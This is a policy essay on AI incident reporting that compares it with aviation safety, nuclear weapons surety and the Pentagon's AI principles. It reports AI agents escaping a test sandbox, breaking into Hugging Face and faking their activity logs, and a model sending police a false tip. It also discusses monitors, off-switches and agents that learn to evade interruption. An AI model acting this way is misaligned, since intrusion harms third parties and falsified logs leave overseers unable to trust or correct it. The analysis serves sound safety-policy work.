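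Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the harm categories did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also points to the exclusion for evaluations. Whether that exclusion applies is arguable, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. An outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and a lawyer could argue that this was reportable deception if it raised catastrophic risk enough. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

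A small gap in the definition of a reportable incident can leave many incidents unreported. Wei and Heim describe state data breach laws that exempted companies from reporting if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Writing a better definition can take years, though. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

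OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required annual outside audits, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The extension would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that escaped its test and was stopped before it reached anyone.

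Zaheed Kara covered that case in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026. He argued that the reporting laws seemed to be missing incidents they should catch, because the public had learned of the year's incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Even the EU, which did receive a report, does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with competitors. All seven of his recommendations have some counterpart in aviation.

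| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest practice in aviation |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Pilots report close calls to NASA, though voluntarily |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The NTSB investigates crashes on test flights, such as that of a Gulfstream G650 in 2011 |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The NTSB |
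| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something | Registration marks and transponder codes |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Flight recorders |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Limited immunity for people who report to NASA |
| Make developers plan and carry out fixes, check that they do, and share the lessons | FAA directives that order a repair on every aircraft of a type |

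The second recommendation departs furthest from earlier thinking about AI. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also took aviation as a model, along with nuclear power and the life sciences, but it covered incidents after deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released. Testing an aircraft endangers mainly the test crew and people living near the airfield, while an AI agent with a route to the internet can reach strangers from inside the laboratory.

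### Who would investigate

OpenAI did let outsiders investigate, but on its own terms. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a report in late August. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Under similar terms, the NTSB could have described the helicopter's last minutes over the Potomac but not the FAA's failure to review its own data.

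The United States has tried a review board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the following year with members from government and industry. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, but its 2024 report on the theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft called the theft preventable and blamed the company's inadequate security culture. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. No law prevented the dismissals, because the board had been created by executive order. A board created by statute is harder to abolish, but the statute does not fully protect its members. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025.

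Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed more than one body for AI. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July, would create an AI Risk Board within NIST, the federal standards institute. The board would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and advice on good practice, but it would not investigate accidents. The bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model at least 21 days before release. Developers that released a model without giving access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

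The bill's other half resembles NASA's reporting system. NIST would collect voluntary reports and protect the confidentiality of those affected. The bill would define a safety incident as any event that materially increases the risk of a system endangering life, health, property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's and could cover a developer's discovery in its own laboratory that a model behaves differently under test. On 29 September 2026, opponents blocked a separate Warner bill to set up an AI Safety Board.

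In November a bipartisan group tried again, proposing a combined board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Other bills propose bodies more like the FAA. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce to write rules, receive incident reports and license outside verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Such an official might hesitate to publicise incidents that cast doubt on the office's own rules. Wei and Heim found that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports for this reason.

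The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November, would combine mandatory incident reports with civil penalties. It would also let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, much as the FAA grounds aircraft. Its sponsors describe it as a floor on which states can build (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January 2027, were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans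 complained that agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a way to report them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published the next day. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Their definition of a near miss covers events that create a reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident, which roughly means an agent breaking out of its operator's limits.

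This is the closest the United States has come to applying the aviation model to AI, but the guidance is voluntary. The choice of Michael is also hard to reconcile with the FAA's reasoning for handing its reports to NASA. His department uses AI and wants to use more of it, so it has an interest in what the reports contain.

### Candour and liability

McGregor warned that companies that write frank incident reports risk handing evidence to plaintiffs, and Hoefer adds that they risk handing it to regulators and prosecutors too. Companies may also be tempted to delay disclosure. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in October.

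Wei and Heim trace the difficulty to two purposes that a reporting system can serve: learning from failures and holding somebody responsible for them. Few systems manage both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from admitting the failures that others could learn from. They suggest a separate channel for each purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, made a similar request in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), urging officials not to design information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations.

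The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report from certain legal consequences. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI would begin with a pilot. The effect of a safe harbour depends largely on what it protects. If it kept only the report itself out of court, a company would lose little by being frank, and an injured person could still sue using other evidence. If it protected the company from claims about the incident, the company could escape liability for carelessness by filing a report.

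Aviation stays close to the first kind. NASA's system spares individual pilots some FAA penalties, and the law keeps the NTSB's report out of court, but the families of dead passengers can still sue the airline. Apart from the law, pilots also have an incentive to avoid crashes because they are on board.

Some evidence suggests that the approach does not transfer easily even to a similar industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential reporting system on the same pattern, run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener. The companies compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Their products also cause harm in so many different settings that no single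 group of professionals sees most of it.

### Failures too large to learn from

This approach assumes that people survive a failure and can study it, which is a good assumption in aviation. Aviation's worst accident, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife, killed 583 people, and the rest of the industry could change its procedures. Still, the industry has sometimes learned more slowly than it should have. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

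Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, applied the point to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is capable enough that a failure would kill everyone.

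A clean record offers little reassurance here. Suppose a dangerous system is used a thousand times without catastrophe, and each use carries the same independent risk. We could then be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 0.3 per cent per use, because a risk of that size would still produce a thousand clean uses about one time in twenty. At 0.3 per cent, the next thousand uses would have a 95 per cent chance of including a catastrophe. Airlines can show that their risk is far lower because they have flown so often and have survived the failures from which they learned what to change.

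The natural reply is that near misses can supply the lessons first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that developers who must succeed on the critical try can still learn from experiments and failures before it. Near misses are also far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in health care they occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. The Hugging Face breach supports the reply. It did limited damage, and according to GovAI, even the narrow investigations that followed produced concrete lessons for building safer systems.

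The reply works only if the near misses share causes with the disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. A fall in chatbot errors could mislead AI developers in the same way. Breaches of containment are better evidence because an agent that seriously escaped human control would probably have to do something similar. But people can report a breach only if they notice it, and a skilled enough agent might avoid detection. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

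The lessons would also have to arrive in time. The NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision, which is quick enough for aircraft that stay in service for decades. But GPT-5 did not exist when the aircraft collided, and eighteen months later OpenAI was testing a successor to GPT-5.6.

If an AI disaster really would be unrecoverable, near-miss reports matter far more for AI than for aviation, because they would also have to provide the lessons that aviation learns from investigating crashes. California's law instead puts actual harm ahead of near misses. Its main categories begin with death, injury or catastrophic damage, and it did not cover the clearest warning of 2026.

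The record at Reagan National gives reason to doubt that reports alone would be enough. The FAA had fifty years of experience learning from near-miss data, and it had records of more than 15,000 close encounters there. Despite this, it did not move the helicopter route until the same kind of encounter ended in a collision that killed 67 people.

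## Nuclear weapons safety and the always/never dilemma

Airlines can learn from crashes because the rest of the industry survives them, but an accidental nuclear explosion would be an unacceptable way to learn about warhead safety. The United States therefore had to make its weapons safe without observing the failure it feared most. Its programme for this, nuclear surety, aims to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

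A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, because an enemy who doubted this might risk an attack. It must also never go off by accident or on the wrong person's command. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called these competing demands the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Feaver told a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that measures that serve one demand can compromise the other.

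### A lock that can stop the right people

The clearest case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) traces the lock to American weapons stationed in Europe during the Cold War, which officials worried allied troops might use without permission. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 despite strong opposition from generals, who resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working in a war. They accepted the locks partly because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front, since Soviet troops who captured them could not fire them.

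Their fear had a basis, because a lock that stops a thief could also stop a crew with a valid order. Suppose a submarine commander needs a 12-digit code to arm his warheads. Bellovin says radio messages reach deeply submerged submarines at one bit a minute. Twelve random digits contain about 40 bits, so the code alone would take some 40 minutes to arrive, and someone would have to survive to send it. The submarine could rise to receive the code faster, but an enemy could then find the submarine more easily.

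For missiles in silos and submarines, the United States settled this conflict in favour of "always". According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, technicians unlock the permissive action links before fitting the warheads to the missile, and other barriers guard against an unauthorised launch. Bellovin also repeats a well-known story that the launch code for American land-based missiles was once 00000000. The Air Force has denied the story, and Bellovin (2004) warns in *The secret code is 00000000* that one popular version confuses permissive action links with a different kind of lock.

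Whether or not the story about the zeros is true, Feaver thinks people often defeat controls in this way. He describes a "paradox of control", in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds that the commanders may not know about.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

Early American bombs were fairly easy to keep safe because crews kept the nuclear core outside the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the core already inside. These were quicker to use and could fit on missiles, but only switches and similar devices prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. In 1958 a briefer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear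 Accident* (2014).

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, and both fell free.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs what happened to the first bomb from government documents and an internal film by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. A pin was supposed to keep the bomb's generator from starting. It came out only if pulled sideways, which made an accidental release unlikely, but a cord let the crew pull it from the cockpit. The twisting of the aircraft as it broke apart pulled the pin, and when the bomb dropped away, the generator gave it power.

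The fall triggered the remaining steps. Pressure switches detected the change in altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The signal did not reach the detonators because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

That switch worked as designed, but it was not a strong safeguard. It needed only a 28-volt signal, which a short circuit in the aircraft could supply, and according to the Sandia film, such switches had operated inadvertently in some 30 incidents. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four safety mechanisms and found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion by "literally the failure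 of two wires to cross".

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on the bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts that the bomb needed to fire. A 1987 Sandia review reports that the conventional explosive went off, but two later Sandia papers describe the bomb as breaking apart without exploding. Searchers never found one of the bomb's uranium-bearing parts, and the government bought an easement to stop anyone from digging there.

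Most of the safeguards on the first bomb did not break. They were there to check that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling, and both were true. The cord on the pin is a small example of the always/never dilemma, since it was there to help the crew arm the bomb but also helped arm it in the accident.

### Three principles and a melting part

A warhead produces its full nuclear explosion only if the conventional explosive around the core squeezes it in the right way. If a crash or fire sets off that explosive, it will probably do so at one point. Designers therefore make warheads one-point safe, which means such a detonation has less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Some early American designs did not meet this standard. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, because the bomb there was going through its normal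 firing sequence.

In the late 1960s, Sandia set up a safety department to study what accidents do to a weapon's electrical parts. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers filled a "burned board room" with the damaged parts and showed it to managers and defence officials. Within two years they had a new approach to design, based on three principles.

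The first is isolation. Metal barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. A genuine order still has to get through, so the barrier contains a "strong link", a mechanical switch that stays in its safe position if an accident damages it.

Incompatibility means that the strong link responds only to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The 28-volt signal at Goldsboro did not meet this requirement. Modern strong links need a "unique signal", which Bellovin describes as a pattern of 24 bits. Random pulses would match such a pattern about once in 17 million attempts. Accidents can also produce regular pulses, so designers have to choose a pattern that regular pulses are unlikely to match. A single wrong pulse locks the switch. The weapon does not store the pattern, which comes from outside when the crew deliberately arms the weapon.

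Because a hot enough fire will destroy any barrier, designers rely on inoperability. They include a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails before the barriers do, for instance by melting at a lower temperature. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel around it softens.

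### How to claim one in a million

Officials had also been unsure how safe a weapon should be. One early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It therefore recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set much stricter limits that still apply. They cover the period before a weapon receives the signal that begins arming. In normal storage and operation, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a chance of about one in 100,000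 that any weapon detonates during their lifetimes. The second would allow a chance of about one in 30,000 across 30 accidents.

Nobody can confirm these figures by testing alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails less than once in a million times, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. Wolfgang points out that this would use up far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

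Engineers break a claim of a very low failure rate into smaller claims about individual safeguards. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for one safeguard. If such safeguards fail independently, the chance that two both fail is one in a million, and that three all fail is one in a billion.

But suppose one fire in 10,000 is hot enough to defeat two safeguards at once. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk, even if each did well in its own tests. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, a Sandia report, warns that analysts frequently neglect this problem. Weaver adds that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

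The claim also rests on physics. Engineers cannot list every possible accident, but they can measure the temperatures at which a weak link melts and a strong link fails. If the gap is wide enough, the weapon should be safe even in a fire that nobody foresaw. Engineers then use computer models and tests of individual parts to check whether heat would reach the weak link in time.

### Scott Sagan and the perfect record

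In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan emphasises that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite many close calls, though she accepts that the risk can never be zero. Officials have sometimes described the risk less carefully. Weaver quotes a 1960s military statement that the chances of a nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely".

The record of no accidental nuclear explosions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had carried a 9 per cent risk of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none would cause one. Several also involved weapons with no core inside, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The record alone is therefore consistent with both a risk of one in a million per accident and a risk many thousands of times greater.

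Scott Sagan, who sided with Perrow in the debate over normal accidents, examined the history of American nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used Feaver's dilemma to explain why he expected trouble, writing that the commands in charge of the weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He also argued that backup systems can create dangers of their own, and that organisations learn poorly from close calls when the people who report them may take the blame.

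One of his cases was the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. But if a bomb had detonated near the base, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which is what an attack would have looked like.

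The documents obtained by the National Security Archive largely support Sagan's argument about learning. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not say how likely some weapons were to detonate in certain accidents. Because no accidental detonation had yet occurred, senior officials chose further studies and gradual improvement. The experts identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still a concern in the 1987 review. By 1990, only half the stockpile had the new safety design.

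The official view has become easier to defend since then, mainly because the hardware changed. A weak link melts in a fire whether or not the crew followed the checklist, so warheads came to depend less on the careful behaviour that Sagan doubted. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop, held by two scientific organisations, whose participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads. But weak links don't protect against a false warning of attack, and Sagan's criticism still applies to the people and computers that would have to judge whether a warning was real.

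### Who has offered the nuclear model for AI

Very few people have presented nuclear surety to officials as a template for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most draw on the first years of the atomic bomb, deterrence, arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the regulation of power plants. Weapon surety hardly appears outside a reference to "Permissive Action Links for AI" in Jeffrey Ding's research on sharing safety technology between rivals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use their own unreleased models, cites two Air Force instructions on nuclear surety.

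Writers more often discuss the use of AI in nuclear systems than nuclear safety as a model for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that AI could improve surety and help with planning and maintenance. Another article in War on the Rocks, borrowing an idea from civil nuclear regulation, proposes that states using AI in nuclear command set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) comes closer to using nuclear safety as a model. It traces formal risk analysis to American nuclear researchers in the Cold War and argues that general-purpose AI models in defence systems should meet established risk thresholds, as other safety-critical equipment does.

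Officials have heard much more about nuclear agencies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, while António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz also describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues for "affirmative safety", which borrows a basic rule of reactor licensing. Developers would have to show in advance that certain risks were below a set threshold, whereas under most current rules the government has to find the danger.

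In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI agency modelled on the NRC and insulated from politics. The Trump administration took a much lighter approach. An executive order that month asked but did not require developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). In August Khanna complained that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had no permanent leader (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)).

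The usual objection to Khanna's model is that nuclear regulation stopped the building of reactors. American utilities began almost none between the late 1970s and the 2010s, and critics blame slow, expensive licensing. But orders had already collapsed by the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing costs rose. The critics are still right about the incentives, because people blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved but rarely for a plant that nobody built. The delay also led to deaths, because utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does. An AI agency could make a similar mistake, for instance by holding back useful medical systems. Whether that harm is worth accepting depends on how likely and how severe an AI catastrophe would be, and we can't determine that from the history of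 reactors.

The NRC is also less independent than it was. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes executive orders in 2025 that gave the White House budget office oversight of the commission's rule-making and required faster licensing. Congress would have to protect an AI agency modeled on the NRC better than it has protected the NRC itself.

### A warhead does not want to go off

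The second of the four assumptions is that the hazardous object does not work against its safeguards. Warheads fit this assumption almost perfectly because they are passive, their design is fixed, and their owners can count them and lock them away.

Surety engineers did think about enemies. A 1959 Sandia study called for weapons that could withstand sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions", and permissive action links are meant to stop thieves and disloyal troops from using a weapon. But these enemies are all people outside the weapon, so engineers did not have to guard against a bomb that would help them or try to learn its own code.

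According to the Sandia report *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, the unique signal pattern "is always the same, is unclassified". Publishing it does no harm because the device guards against accidents such as fires, which cannot make use of the information. Bellovin accordingly calls the device "a safety system, not a security system". Requiring an AI agent to send a fixed pattern before deleting a company's files would likewise prevent it from deleting them through a random error, but would not stop an agent that had decided to delete them and could look up the pattern. To stop that agent, the company would need a secret code, as in a permissive action link, and would have to keep the agent from finding it or talking somebody into revealing it.

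Hoffmann found that most recorded AI failures are ordinary errors, and safeguards against errors are worth having. But a developer may not know whether a given failure is an ordinary error. Agents have already worked around restrictions while carrying out their tasks, and a barrier built for accidents gives little protection when getting past it helps an agent reach its goal.

Some ideas from nuclear surety still apply to advanced AI. Several independent safeguards are worth having, although developers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail when an agent can keep looking for a gap. Using different kinds of safeguards makes a gap harder to find. Two AI monitors trained on the same data may miss the same trick, whereas a monitor and a physical disconnection from the network are less likely to fail together.

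Two-person control can also be applied to AI, because it restricts people. The military does not leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon, and an AI company could require two employees to approve copying a model or giving an agent new permissions. This guards against a thief or a careless engineer. It is less useful if both employees rely on the agent's account of what it is doing, as the paired reviewers in the British visa case deferred to the software.

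Bellovin's further lesson for computer security is to find the one path that every use must take and block it. In a warhead, that path is the supply of electrical energy to the detonators. A developer can approximate this by sending all of an agent's actions through a single checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. That becomes harder once the agent has a browser, an email account and permission to write its own programs.

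Other parts of surety do not carry over to AI. Counting items and locking them away works poorly for software that anyone with access can copy, and Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. AI models also have no obvious weak link, since disabling one copy leaves the others running. Evidence goes out of date faster too, because developers replace AI models within months, while a warhead may serve for 30 years with much the same design.

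Numerical safety limits are probably the most important thing lost when nuclear weapons safety is applied to AI. Walske's limits are credible to the extent that engineers understand metals, circuits and explosives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens the safeguards that advanced AI may need to a reactor's control rods and emergency cooling, but it also contrasts the physics behind nuclear weapons with the "atheoretical tinkering" of much AI research. An official could write "one in a million" into an AI contract, but nobody could yet support that figure with an argument like the one about melting temperatures.

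The always/never dilemma applies to AI, and in one respect it is worse. The order to use a warhead will probably never come, so a barrier that stops it from doing anything causes little disruption from day to day. Customers want AI agents to act all day, often without asking, so every barrier interrupts some useful work. The subordinates Feaver describes had reason to work around their controls even though they hardly ever used the weapons, and users of AI agents have such a reason every few minutes.

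## The Pentagon's 2020 principles: reliable and governable AI

Armed forces keep warheads in storage, but they want to use AI all the time, in payroll offices as well as in combat. In July 2018 the US Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, to propose ethical principles for using AI. The Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, worked for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested its draft in a classified session, using current intelligence about possible uses of AI in war. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

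The department adopted the five principles in February 2020, with some changes of wording. "Responsible" means that people exercise judgement over AI systems and answer for the results. "Equitable" means that the systems avoid unintended bias, and "traceable" means that experts can understand and audit them. The last two principles, "reliable" and "governable", come closest to the accident framing because they give engineers the task of making failures rarer and stopping the ones that happen.

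The Board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had logged over 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident, as evidence that the department could run dangerous machinery safely. But naval reactors are a mature technology, and the Board conceded that traditional testing was not enough for some machine-learning systems.

### What the two words require

The adopted wording, which GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* reproduces, differs from the Board's draft in several places.

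| | Board's draft, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: scope | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Reliable: what to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: how to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
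| Governable: when to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

A use is well defined if somebody has written it down in enough detail to test. Under this principle, a program that works well at finding trucks in daytime photographs of a desert is not yet reliable for finding them in snow. Both versions also require testing and assurance across a system's whole life cycle, so the department has to keep checking the program after updates and when conditions change.

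The department replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness", meaning whether a system does its job. Testers can still examine robustness as part of safety, so the change may matter little in practice.

The first half of the "governable" principle requires a system that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. This is very demanding, because the designers have to give the system some way of recognising them. The second half requires a way to stop the system by disengaging or deactivating it. Disengaging takes it off its task, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, while deactivating turns it off.

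The Board amended its draft at the last minute to stress that people must be able to deactivate a harmful system, according to the blog post *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019). The draft also allowed for automated disengagement. The Board had debated an off switch in public. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* considers why the switch might have to be automatic. A person can be too slow, as Danzig had warned the year before. The adopted text does not specify who or what operates the switch. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters only that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system (PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*).

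The department also dropped the word "escalatory". The Board had worried about a "flash war", in which opposing AI systems react to each other faster than leaders can find a way out. It suggested safeguards like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices hit a set limit. "Unintended behavior" is broad enough to include escalation, but an engineer could easily overlook that. In a flash war, each system might respond exactly as its designers intended, so an operator who watched only one side's system would see no reason to switch it off.

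### What the Board wrote about losing control

The supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* mostly discusses ordinary failures, such as an image classifier that mistakes a turtle for a rifle. It comes closest to misalignment in a footnote about whether the Defense Department should design AI systems that it can disable completely. The Board noted that the department already has weapons it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. But the Board thought concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as a reason for its wording.

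The Board also discussed a related problem, which is that a system that learns by trial and error may treat an interruption as a bad result and learn to avoid whatever led to it. Suppose a supply robot earns points for each delivery, and its operator stops it whenever it crosses a runway. The robot might learn to stay off the runway, or it might learn to cross when the operator is away. The Board cited research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that learning systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. Because that research is about keeping interruptions from distorting what a system learns, it is much less reassuring about a system that already understands what the off switch does and can plan around it.

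### What a programme manager had to show

In June 2022 the department published a strategy and "implementation pathway" to put the principles into practice. It assigned Pentagon offices tasks such as training staff and developing testing tools. A summary sheet from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2022), repeated the 2020 wording of "governable" and quoted Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, saying that AI systems "only work when they are based in trust". But the pathway contained no single test that the manager of an ordinary AI project had to pass. A voluntary toolkit followed in 2023 to help project teams identify risks and record how they had dealt with them.

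Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, set a stricter process for managers of autonomous weapons. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive's list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes, lost communications and enemy hacking. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include software that pursues a goal of its own.

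Unless the weapon fell under an exemption, its manager needed approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the manager had to show that the design let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that it minimised the risk of unintended engagements or loss of control. The manager also needed a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing.

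By the second review, the manager needed test results from realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to confuse the weapon. Operators needed training and clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. The weapon had to complete an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break it off or request further instructions. These requirements make "governable" much more concrete than the 2020 text does.

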